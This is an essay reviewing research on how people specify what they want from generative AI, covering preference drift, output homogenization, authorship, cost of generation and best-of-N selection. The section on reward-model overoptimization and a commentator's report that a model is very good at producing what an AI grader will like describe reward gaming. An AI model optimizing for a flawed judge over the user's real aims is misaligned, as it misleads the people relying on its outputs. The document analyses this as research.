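These changes support different views of preferences. The developer who reconsidered hashtags may have found a case that the specification's wording had never covered. Accepting "most" instead of "all" looks more like shifting the standard towards what the model could do, though it could also have been a reasonable correction if the first rule was stricter than the task required. We can't tell which it was from the developers' comments.

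Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, because new outputs would keep raising new cases. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover students' mistakes. That seems plausible for a product that handles a constant stream of new tweets. It is less clear for the advertiser, who needs one picture and may settle on their criteria after seeing a dozen. The study had nine participants, one main task and short sessions, so it shows that criteria can drift but not how often or for how long.

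### How can a system allow for changing preferences?

If people work out some of what they want by looking at outputs, a system should show them drafts early. One of the developers thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. A few rough breakfast pictures could show the advertiser whether they care about the napkins. The drafts should differ, because five versions of the same kitchen might make that kitchen seem like the only possibility.

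People also need to be able to change earlier answers. Several developers went back to correct their grades, but they couldn't add a criterion without finishing the process and starting again. One developer twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, although they didn't think it was bad. Treating every answer as final may encourage this. A system could instead let the advertiser withdraw "no tablecloths" and then re-evaluate the pictures it had rejected for that reason.

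A system that stores people's preferences should record the date of each one and the request it came from. Simon and colleagues (2008) found evidence that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and aren't bound by them in later decisions. So an advertiser's choice of dark wood for a winter catalogue may reveal little about what they want in spring.

Dates alone don't determine which memories are useful. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, point out that most memory systems retrieve past messages on a similar topic, which may include preferences the person has since abandoned. They instead score a past message by how much it helps to predict the right answer to the current request:

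score = log P(answer, given the request and the message) − log P(answer, given the request alone)

A message that raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80% is worth 2 bits, because it quadruples that probability. In real use the system doesn't have the right answer, so Qin and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages would score highly. On four multiple-choice tests of memory and personalization, it averaged 84.9%, compared with 64.1% for a model that was given the person's whole history and 65.6% for the best competing memory system. Training on other questions from the same tests may account for part of the gain. But the low score with the whole history suggests that a longer history doesn't help much if the model can't identify which parts still apply.

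Tests of elicitation need to change too. Asking people to recreate a photograph is a good way to measure whether a system can find out what they already have in mind, but a system could do very well at this and still be bad at helping people who haven't decided what they want. For those people, researchers could measure whether they still like the result a week later, or whether they prefer it to what they would have made with another tool.

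### When does elicitation become influence?

Any question directs attention to something, so some influence is unavoidable, and it can be welcome. If a photographer shows the advertiser what diffuse light looks like and the advertiser loves it, the photographer has changed what the advertiser will ask for, but has also given them useful information. It is harder to defend a system that gets the advertiser to choose dark wood just by showing it last.

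Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment shows how asking people what they want can gradually become influencing them. Afterwards, the two researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals, and put increasing pressure on those who wouldn't change their answers. They explained how someone could exploit the inconsistency. One student, for example, preferred the safe bet but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 400. The student would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the trader could start again.

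Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the trader, and two refused. The new answers were more consistent but not necessarily closer to what the students wanted. Some students may have recognized a mistake, and others may have given in to a persistent researcher.

A system can't find out whether it changed people's minds just by asking them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, and many then shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one. The researchers could detect the change only because they had recorded the original opinions. A system that might influence the advertiser should therefore save the advertiser's first description before showing any drafts or suggestions.

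That record can show a change but not its cause, which an experiment with random assignment could help identify. Suppose a company randomly gives similar customers one of two image generators, the first drawing dark tables by default and the second pale ones. Everyone sees good pictures of both before making a final choice. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second choose dark wood, the defaults have shifted choices by 20 percentage points. The customers probably didn't lack information about the alternative, because both groups saw it. If both groups instead moved from 30% to 50% dark wood, the customers may have discovered something they liked about dark tables, although something else the generators had in common could have influenced them.

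Such an experiment measures average influence, so it can't show whether a particular advertiser's taste is their own. To test one advertiser, a system could occasionally repeat an old choice with the pictures in a different order, or start a new request from a different default. If the advertiser's answer keeps changing with the order, the system shouldn't store it as a preference. If the answer stays the same, the preference is stable, but an earlier suggestion could still have created it.

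## When do people settle for an output they did not quite want?

Even someone with a clear and stable preference may not express it, because doing so takes effort. Suppose the advertiser wants a very plain kitchen and the image generator draws a moderately decorated one. They could describe the kitchen they want, photograph one themselves or accept the generated picture. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin work out which option a person should choose and how the variety of outputs changes if everyone chooses this way.

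### Accept, describe or work alone

Their model covers one feature of an output, such as how plain the kitchen is. Each person has a preferred value for it, θ, and these values follow a bell curve across the population, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI's prior is the same bell curve, so it is accurate about people in general, and the default output is the average, 0.

The person can send a message, s, that is right on average but imprecise, as "fairly plain" would be. The AI then takes a weighted average of the message and the default:

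output = (1 − v) × s + v × default

Here v is the weight left on the default. It is 1 if the person says nothing and gets closer to 0 as the message becomes more precise.

The fidelity error in this model is the expected squared distance between the output and θ. If d is the distance between θ and the population's mean, then

fidelity error = v²d² + v(1 − v)

The first term comes from the pull towards the default, and the second from the imprecision of the message. The communication cost is λ × (−½ ln v), where −½ ln v is the amount of information in the message and λ is the price of one unit. (The unit is about 1.44 bits, because ln is the natural logarithm.) The price is high for someone in a hurry, and low for someone who cares a lot about the result. If λ is 1, the two costs add up to

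loss = v²(d² − 1) + v − ½ ln v

The person chooses the v between 0 and 1 that makes this loss smallest. They then compare it with Γ, the cost of doing the task alone, which would give them exactly what they want. In the paper's main example, λ is 1 and Γ is 1.4. These results are calculations from the paper's formulas, not measurements of real people:

| Distance from the mean (d) | Best choice | Weight on the default (v) | Fidelity error | Communication cost | Total loss |
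|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accept the default | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.866 | Accept the default | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Describe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Describe | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | Describe | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| 5 | Work alone | – | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |

People accept the default if their preferences are within about 0.87 standard deviations of the mean, which is true of about 61% of the population. People between about 0.87 and 4.05 standard deviations from the mean describe what they want. Only about one person in 20,000 is further out and works alone.

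Suppose the advertiser is at 2, so they want a plainer kitchen than about 98% of people do. Each halving of v takes another 0.35 in effort. The first halving, from 1 to 0.5, is well worth it because it cuts the fidelity error from 4 to 1.25. The second cuts the error to 0.44. A third would cut it to 0.17, an improvement of only 0.27, which is less than the effort required. The advertiser does best to stop when v is about 0.22, having conveyed only 1.1 bits. On average they get a kitchen at 1.57 rather than 2.

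People just below 0.87 get the outputs furthest from what they wanted. Their fidelity error is about 0.75, twice the advertiser's. The default is noticeably wrong for them, but not wrong enough to be worth correcting. More unusual people have a higher total loss, but more of that loss is effort, which gets them a picture closer to their taste.

In this model, each person settles because getting a better output would take more effort than it is worth to them, not because they have made a mistake.

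### Why outputs become more alike

If 61% of people accept the default, all of them get the same kitchen. People who describe what they want, like the advertiser, also get something closer to the mean than they asked for. The same formulas give a variance of about 0.53 across everyone's outputs, compared with 1 for their preferences. Castro, Gao and Martin prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs always vary less than preferences, and that they vary even less as communication takes more effort.

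If communication becomes easier and λ falls from 1 to 0.25, the share of people who accept the default drops from 61% to about 46%, and the advertiser's fidelity error drops from 0.36 to 0.10. A well-chosen question or a reference image could lower λ in this way, although λ can't reach zero while there are limits on how fast people convey information.

If working alone were easy enough that Γ fell below 0.75, nobody would describe what they wanted. People near the mean would accept the default, and everyone else would do the task themselves and get exactly what they wanted. Doing it yourself is realistic for a two-line email but much less so for a photorealistic image of a kitchen, so we might expect people to settle more often with pictures.

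### What happens if developers train on the results?

Some of these outputs will end up in the training data for later models. Castro, Gao and Martin study an extreme case where the outputs of one generation become the whole prior of the next. Because those outputs are bunched around the mean, the new prior is narrower, and the same message moves the output less. People then have to say more to get what they got before. Many decide the extra effort isn't worth it, so their outputs move closer to the default and the next prior is narrower still.

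In simulations where everyone uses the AI, the variance of outputs falls over the generations. Outputs gather at the mean, but smaller clusters also form on either side of it, because people who make an effort get pulled towards the nearest cluster. For the advertiser, the AI might draw average kitchens and one style of plain kitchen, with little in between.

If there is a limit to how unusual a preference can be, all outputs become identical after a finite number of generations. Without a limit, some people will always want something far enough from the default to keep describing it, so outputs never all become identical, though their variance could still shrink towards zero. The researchers believe this happens when preferences follow a bell curve, but they haven't proved it.

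Three things can slow or stop the decline:

- **Working alone.** If people can do the task themselves at a finite cost, the variance never falls below a certain positive level. In simulations it goes up and down. The most unusual people give up on the AI, their work brings variety back into the training data, and the improved AI wins them back.
- **Adding human work.** The source of this work matters more than the amount. Adding 1% from people with the most extreme preferences kept the variance at 0.57, while adding 50% from people near the mean kept it at only 0.05.
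- **Making communication cheaper.** This has to happen quickly. Once the prior has collapsed to a single point, no message can move the output, however easy it is to send.

The loop is much harsher than real training, because developers don't have to discard older human work when they train a new model. The paper cites research in which models avoided collapse because AI-generated data accumulated alongside the original human data. The spiral is better read as a warning against training mainly on recent AI-assisted content than as a forecast.

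### Do AI-assisted texts really become more alike?

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful (roughly, more suitable for publication) than the unaided stories.

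But each story was more similar to the other stories written under the same conditions. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. Unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points on this scale, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while readers get less varied stories.

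Other studies have mostly found similar results. The 2025 meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* found that people working with AI produced ideas that were about 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. It combined only six results, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3.

The effect isn't inevitable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) gave writers ideas from AI models playing a variety of characters, and their stories were no more alike than those of unaided writers. The sample was smaller than Doshi and Hauser's, but the result makes sense, because people who are given different defaults can produce different outputs even if they all accept them.

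But more variety doesn't mean people get what they want. An image generator that drew a random style of kitchen for each customer would produce varied pictures, but the advertiser would be no more likely to get a plain one. In the model of Castro, Gao and Martin, adding randomness to the output would increase the fidelity error for a given message.

These experiments are also weak evidence for the model's explanation, because the writers may not have had a story in mind before they saw the AI's idea. If they adopted the idea because they liked it, their stories would become more alike without anyone settling for less than they wanted.

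### Where the model is too simple

The model covers only one feature, but real outputs have many. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) shows that some features can converge while others stay diverse. Burtch analysed 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and 2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Many of these programs contain a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers often choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

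Variable names and routines for loading data also became more alike. The programs' overall approaches did not detectably converge over time, although they were slightly more alike in contests with more AI-written code. Burtch suggests that people specify the method they want and leave the rest to the AI. Kaggle also rewards people for finding a better method than their rivals, so approaches could converge more in other settings.

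This fits the model if we apply it to each feature separately, with a low λ for features people care about. It also shows that similarity can be harmless to the individual. Hardly anyone has a preference between 42 and 43, so a programmer who accepts 42 hasn't settled for anything.

Another assumption is that people know both what they want and what the AI will produce if they say nothing. The previous section gave reasons to doubt the first. If seeing a decorated kitchen makes the advertiser like decorated kitchens more, their final picture will be closer to their taste than the model predicts, but everyone's pictures will be even more alike. The second is also doubtful. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) argues that people don't realize how similar their AI-assisted ideas are to other people's. Someone who wants an unusual story may therefore accept a common one.

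*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the idea that people settle. In its experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them were allowed to use AI. Those who had AI write much of the text found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers found theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. The share of neutral essays was also 69% higher in this group than among unaided writers.

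According to the model, heavy users should be satisfied because they saved effort. But they reported about as much struggle as the people who wrote unaided. Perhaps they didn't care much about having their own voice in an essay for a study, or perhaps they would have struggled more without help. They also chose how much to use the AI, so they may have differed from the other writers to begin with.

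The model also assumes a perfect AI, which gives a message the weight it deserves. A complete draft is a very precise message, so an AI that only has to correct it should give almost no weight to its own default. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT. They gave three AI models the essays and an expert's feedback. The AI models changed the meaning more than the students did in their own revisions, and moved the essays in a common direction. They did so even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. An AI model asked to fix the grammar removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

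The three models were small and inexpensive, and better ones may follow such instructions more closely. But when a model doesn't follow them closely, describing a preference in more detail won't fully prevent an unwanted result. The writer also has to check the edits, which takes effort that Castro, Gao and Martin's model leaves out.

An AI's prior can also be wrong about people in general, for example by being too narrow. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than people's in all five datasets. According to Castro, Gao and Martin, almost all the harm from a narrow prior falls on people with unusual preferences. They find that if everyone uses the AI, a prior slightly wider than the population's would be better on average than an accurate one.

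The model's default may also differ from what the average person wants. If its default kitchen becomes slightly more decorated than that, nearly half of people are better off and the rest are worse off, so average satisfaction barely changes. A developer who monitors only satisfaction might never notice that pictures have become more decorated across the whole population.

Other assumptions seem to matter less. The researchers also simulated people who see the output before deciding whether to use it, and populations with two peaks or no peak. Variety still declined when everyone used the AI.

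### Who makes the decisions in a long text?

In *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing*, Kreminski (2024) treats a 1,500-word text as the result of at least 1,500 decisions. Until recently, a writer had to make nearly all of them. Someone who types "write me a story about a cat pirate" makes only a few, and the AI makes the rest. Kreminski calls the result the "dearth of the author" because the writer's intent is spread so thinly over the text.

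Kreminski's *Endless Forms Most Similar* makes a longer version of the argument in terms of information. When two people write stories with the same AI model, only their prompts and random sampling can make the stories differ, because everything else comes from the model. So if their prompts are short and similar, their stories will probably have similar characters and plots.

At the earlier rough estimate of one bit per character, a 20-word prompt contains about 100 bits and a 1,500-word story about 7,500, so the prompt can account for little more than 1% of the story's information. But this understates the author's contribution, because most of the other bits only determine the wording. An author who cares about the ending and the captain's personality, and specifies both in the prompt, may have made every decision that matters to them.

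People can also make decisions by choosing among outputs, and some artists reject dozens of images before they accept one. Choosing one image from 64 conveys up to 6 bits of information, and changing the prompt after each attempt conveys more. Kreminski points out that none of this work is visible in the final picture, which looks just as detailed as one accepted at the first attempt. That may be why some people call AI art soulless while artists who put a lot of thought into it find the accusation baffling.

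Leaving decisions to the AI matters most when the reader wants to learn something about the author. The guests at Taylor's retirement party want to hear what a best friend has to say. If the AI invents a touching theme the friend never thought of, the toast may be better written but worse as a message from the friend. Nobody reads the assembly instructions for a table to learn about the person who wrote them, so the writer can leave everything except the facts to the AI. Leaving decisions to the AI also matters when the author writes to work out what they think, because they may skip that thinking if the AI chooses the argument.

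Kreminski expects inexperienced writers to leave more decisions to the AI because they are less able to spot a cliché and may treat the AI as an authority. That is plausible, but Doshi and Hauser found that more and less creative writers asked for AI ideas equally often. They measured creativity with a short word-association test, though, which doesn't measure writing experience.

One remedy is for the AI to offer questions, outlines or criticism instead of finished prose, so that the writer still has to decide how to use them. Another is for the writer to make the decisions that affect the most text. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested where one person's contribution has the most effect. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or AI agent at each stage. Stories made by AI alone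 were more creative than those made by people alone, but less diverse.

The researchers then gave people one role and left the rest to AI. When people wrote the plan, the stories were more diverse than the all-AI ones and just as creative. Having people revise also added diversity but made the stories less creative. Having them write or review the draft added much less diversity than having them plan. The study measured how much the stories differed from one another, not how closely they matched what the planners had imagined, so a planner could still have ended up with a distinctive story that wasn't the one they wanted.

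## What happens to specification when generation becomes cheap?

People settle for a default because getting something better would take too much effort. Part of that effort has been waiting and paying for further attempts, and this part is shrinking fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, hard science and games of skill. The price fell 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

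*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, between 5-fold and 10-fold per year. Neither estimate covers pictures, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. But even at 5-fold per year, something that costs a dollar today would cost less than a cent in three years. If generation were free, could the advertiser stop describing the breakfast picture and instead pick the right one from a million drawn by the model?

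### Describing or browsing

Here is a simple model of that choice, with invented numbers. The advertiser's request is missing B bits, so one picture in 2^B would satisfy them. They describe b of those bits, which takes s seconds per bit, and then look through pictures until they find a good one. Every bit they leave out doubles the number of pictures they can expect to go through:

total cost = s × b + (g + e) × 2^(B − b)

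Here g is the time it takes to generate a picture, or the equivalent in fees, and e is the time it takes to evaluate one, both in seconds. Let B be 20, s be 20 seconds per bit and e be 2. Typing a bit takes much less than 20 seconds, but s includes working out what to say. At first g is 60, so each picture either takes a minute to make or carries a fee that bothers the advertiser as much as losing a minute.

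| Situation | Bits described | Pictures inspected | Describing (seconds) | Generating and inspecting (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation costs 60 | 20 | 1 | 400 | 62 | 462 |
| Generation is free | 16.1 | 14.4 | 323 | 29 | 352 |
| Generation is free, no description | 0 | 1,048,576 | 0 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |

The top two rows show the fastest strategy for each generation time. When each picture takes a minute to generate, the advertiser should describe everything. When pictures are generated instantly, the advertiser should describe about 16 bits and browse about 14 pictures. That saves 110 seconds, but 60 of those are the minute that the single picture used to take. Describing still takes 323 of the remaining 352 seconds. Browsing with no description would take 24 days without sleep.

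Description grows in proportion to the number of bits, while blind search grows exponentially. The cheapest number of pictures to inspect is

s / ((g + e) × ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. B doesn't appear in this formula, so a more demanding request calls for more description but no more browsing. If the advertiser became fussier and B rose to 30, the best strategy would take another 200 seconds, and blind search would take 68 years.

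Each time the cost of a picture halves, the advertiser can leave out one more bit, which saves 20 seconds. A 13-fold fall in price is 3.7 halvings, which would save about 74 seconds if it applied to the whole cost of a picture, but it applies only to the generation cost, g. The two seconds of looking stay the same, so the savings stop growing once generation is free.

Even free generation may not encourage any browsing when outputs take longer to evaluate. Reading a 200-word letter takes about 50 seconds. With e at 50, the formula gives less than one letter, so the writer should describe everything and read one draft. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article notes that the price of open-ended work also includes retries, checking and the person who signs off, and expects that total to fall much more slowly.

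Some bits are harder to describe than others, which the model ignores. The advertiser can easily ask for an oak table but may have no words for a kitchen that feels lived-in. Suppose 6 of the 20 bits are tacit. The advertiser would then describe the other 14 and look through 64 pictures on average, which takes just under seven minutes. With 12 tacit bits, they would need about 4,100 pictures and well over two hours. Cheap generation helps most with preferences that people can recognize but not state, but the search becomes long when there are many of them.

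### Breeding pictures

Blind search is wasteful because it doesn't use the advertiser's rejections to choose the next pictures. In interactive evolution, a program shows a screen of pictures, the viewer picks a favourite, and the program fills the next screen with variations on it. The biologist Richard Dawkins described an early version in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), where the pictures were stick figures that could come to look like insects or trees. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims applied the method to mathematical formulas, which a parallel computer turned into colourful textures.

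In principle, choosing one picture from 16 conveys up to 4 bits, so five screens could supply all 20 bits. At two seconds per picture, that would take less than three minutes, half as long as the best mixture of describing and browsing. But the program makes its variations at random instead of choosing ones that would divide the remaining possibilities evenly. Many differ in ways the viewer doesn't care about, and the change the viewer wants may not turn up for several screens.

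In a 2001 survey of interactive evolutionary computation, the engineer Hideyuki Takagi treated human fatigue as the field's main practical problem. Viewers tired so quickly that sessions usually had to stop after 10 to 20 generations, with few pictures in each, while an automatic evolutionary search can run for thousands. Computers have become much faster since then, but that hasn't made people any better at evaluating pictures.

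One way round this was to spread the work over many people. On the website Picbreeder, which opened in 2007, visitors could save a picture and others could continue breeding from it. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, started from someone's picture of an alien face and bred a car, which he hadn't been looking for. Stanley and Brian Woolley later had a program try to recreate pictures that visitors had bred, scoring each attempt by its similarity to the target. It mostly failed, because the early ancestors of a picture often looked nothing like it, and a search that selected for similarity discarded them. Browsing can therefore help people discover pictures they like, even when it is a poor way to reach one they already have in mind.

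### Do more options put people off?

A large set of options could also make choosing harder, apart from the time it takes. In an experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set out either 6 or 24 jams on a tasting table in a shop. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

A later meta-analysis, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010), combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found that offering more options had an average effect of almost exactly zero. The results varied a lot, though, with more options putting people off in some experiments and appealing to them in others.

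Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman tried to explain this variation in a 2015 meta-analysis of 99 results. They found that large sets cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they have to choose rather than just browse. After accounting for these conditions, they did find a reliable effect of set size.

So there is no fixed number at which breakfast pictures become too many. An advertiser who knows they need the whole oak table in view can dismiss most of a large set at a glance. Someone who has no idea what they want and is choosing among 24 attractive kitchens, each good in a different way, is closer to the conditions that produce overload. But most of these experiments used ready-made products, whereas a person who dislikes all 24 pictures can ask for others.

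### Handing the choice to a judge

A program may be able to look through a million pictures when a person can't. In best-of-N selection, a generator makes N outputs and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In the cost model, cutting the time to judge each picture from 2 seconds to 0.002 would reduce the total from 352 seconds to 153, with the advertiser describing only about 6 bits. But this works only if the reward model can supply the other 14 bits, which requires it to have learned the advertiser's taste. If it was trained on other people's ratings, it would choose according to their taste instead.

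Selection helped in the earlier experiments with chatbot answers and phone screens, but it can go wrong when N is large. An earlier calculation assumed that a judge's scores and a person's utilities follow bell curves, in which case a larger N always helps, though by less and less. Real judges also have blind spots. Among 10,000 pictures, a few may have a peculiar feature that the judge overrates, and best-of-N will pick one of them.

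Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller judges on its verdicts. They then picked outputs with the smaller judges. As N grew, the small judge's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed the formula

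true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how hard the selection pushes, α is how good the judge is at first, and β is how quickly it goes wrong. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values):

| Outputs to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

With this judge, choosing from 10,000 outputs is slightly worse than choosing from 10. In the experiments, judges trained on more data went wrong later in the search, so a better judge lets people choose from more outputs before the results get worse. But the people running the search normally see only the judge's score, which keeps rising after the true gain starts to fall. The simplest precaution is to have a person look at a few of the selected outputs now and then.

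### Can models match expert taste?

Current models could be better judges than the small reward models of 2022. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests them on research proposals, where expert taste matters a lot, by having them choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs where a researcher was very confident and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart.

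The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Another human researcher would agree with them on an estimated 77%. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than a coin toss, and almost all the other models' scores were consistent with guessing.

Fable 5 did much better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. That is a tiny sample, but best-of-N requires choosing among answers to the same request. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

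Opus 5, also from Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test may partly explain these low scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions, so there was little shared taste for the models to match until Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases.

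Other results on models' judgment are mixed. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading models on 1,099 real research proposals and found that they persistently overestimated how sound the methods were. But in *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at choosing which experiments to run. A plausible explanation is that an experiment's value shows up in its results, so models can learn from those as well as from people's opinions. An advertiser's breakfast picture has no comparable result unless the advertiser tracks how many tables it sells.

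Being good at hard problems doesn't seem to guarantee being good at working out what someone wants. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, which is roughly what value-of-information reasoning recommends. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but often fails to see what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one commentator's impression, but we would expect it if the model had been trained too hard to satisfy an imperfect judge.

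### Is a precise specification just code?

Software is the best place to test these ideas because AI models now write so much of it. Many people in the field think specification is now the scarce part. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the gap between what a developer means and what the program does "the bottleneck", and argues that closing it will decide whether AI makes software more reliable or only more plentiful. *The Specification Spectrum* adds that software has always involved guesswork. Programmers who use someone else's library rarely read its code and have to guess how it behaves from a short description, and now the model has to guess what the programmer wants.

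If that is right, engineers could write specifications and leave the code to AI agents. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez objects that a specification precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to turn into code, or something very like it, so writing it saves no work.

The main example is Symphony, a program for managing coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and invited people to have an agent build their own version. The document lists database fields one by one and includes passages of outright code. It also says how long to wait before retrying a failed task:

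delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum delay)

The delay is in milliseconds, and the default maximum is five minutes. In plain English, the formula means "wait ten seconds after the first failure, double the wait after each further failure, and never wait more than five minutes." This version is easier to read, but it is just as exact as the formula and longer, which is Gonzalez's point.

Symphony's specification was already one-sixth as long as the program it described, but that wasn't enough for Claude Code to build a working version. When Gonzalez had it build Symphony in the programming language Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even after Claude fixed them, the program made no progress on a test task, creating an empty repository (a folder for code). Making the specification longer would bring it closer to the length of the program itself, like the map in Borges's story that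 is as big as the empire.

Gonzalez also doubts that writing specifications makes people think harder. It did when teams wrote them as a way to think, but a company that adopts them to save time will write them hurriedly. Parts of Symphony's specification read as if an AI model had written them, with many precise-looking sentences and no clear purpose.

This is a good argument against expecting exact behaviour from a vague document, but a weaker argument that specifications save nothing, because most people don't need exact behaviour everywhere. If nobody minds whether the second wait is 20 seconds or 30, "wait longer after each failure, up to a few minutes" is shorter than the formula and leaves out nothing anyone cares about. Someone who asks for an ordinary to-do list may be happy with most of what a model would write. A company with an unusual product has to specify more, because the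 model's prior can't supply what makes it unusual.

The failed build is also only one attempt, with an agent from early 2026. Gonzalez mentions that most programs for reading YAML, a common file format, don't fully follow its specification, even though it is very detailed and comes with tests. But this seems to be a different problem from the one Gonzalez has in mind, because the people who wrote those programs had all the information they needed and still made mistakes.

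Brooker (2025) describes specification as a loop in which the developer sees a version of the program, says what is wrong with it and sees another. Both sides tend to picture it instead as a document that someone finishes before the work starts. Developers have always worked out what to build through conversations, sketches and examples, and language models let them do this with a computer too. The loop fits the evidence that people discover some of their criteria by looking at outputs. It also saves developers from writing down anything the model gets right by itself, though they have to notice what it gets wrong, which can be difficult in a large program.

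### Judging examples instead of reading code

Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, show how easily a mistake can hide. They use the case of a developer who wants a regular expression, a compact pattern that a program uses to check text, for dates with the day first. GPT-5 produced this:

`^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$`

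The pattern actually puts the month first, so it rejects 25-12-2025. Few people would spot that by reading the pattern, but anyone who saw Christmas Day marked as an invalid date would know something was wrong.

Their tool, PICK, has a model write about four candidate patterns. It then calculates short pieces of text that some candidates accept and others reject, and asks the person which ones should be valid. A candidate is out after two disagreements with the person. Here is their example for file paths on a Unix computer, with candidates R1 to R4:

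| Path | Person's answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Valid | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| ../a/ | Valid | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| /a | Valid | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| // | Not valid | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

R3 drops out after two answers, R2 after three and R1 after four, which leaves R4. In theory, two yes/no answers are enough to pick one candidate out of four. The extra answers protect against mistakes. When Prasad and colleagues eliminated candidates after a single disagreement, many people ended up with no candidates, and allowing two disagreements made this outcome 27% less common on average.

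Ending up with no candidates can also be useful. It may mean that none was right or that the person's answers contradicted each other, and in either case they shouldn't accept the model's first suggestion. In the user studies, people chose regular expressions and access-control rules more accurately with PICK. With a logic for describing sequences of events, novices using PICK did as well as people with training.

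The method works only for restricted languages, in which a computer can always find an example that distinguishes two candidate programs. No procedure can do that for every pair of ordinary programs. The examples also have to be easy to judge, and Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that people often mislabel them. Their system, Socrates, groups candidate programs by behaviour and has the user pick the intended behaviour from a short multiple-choice list.

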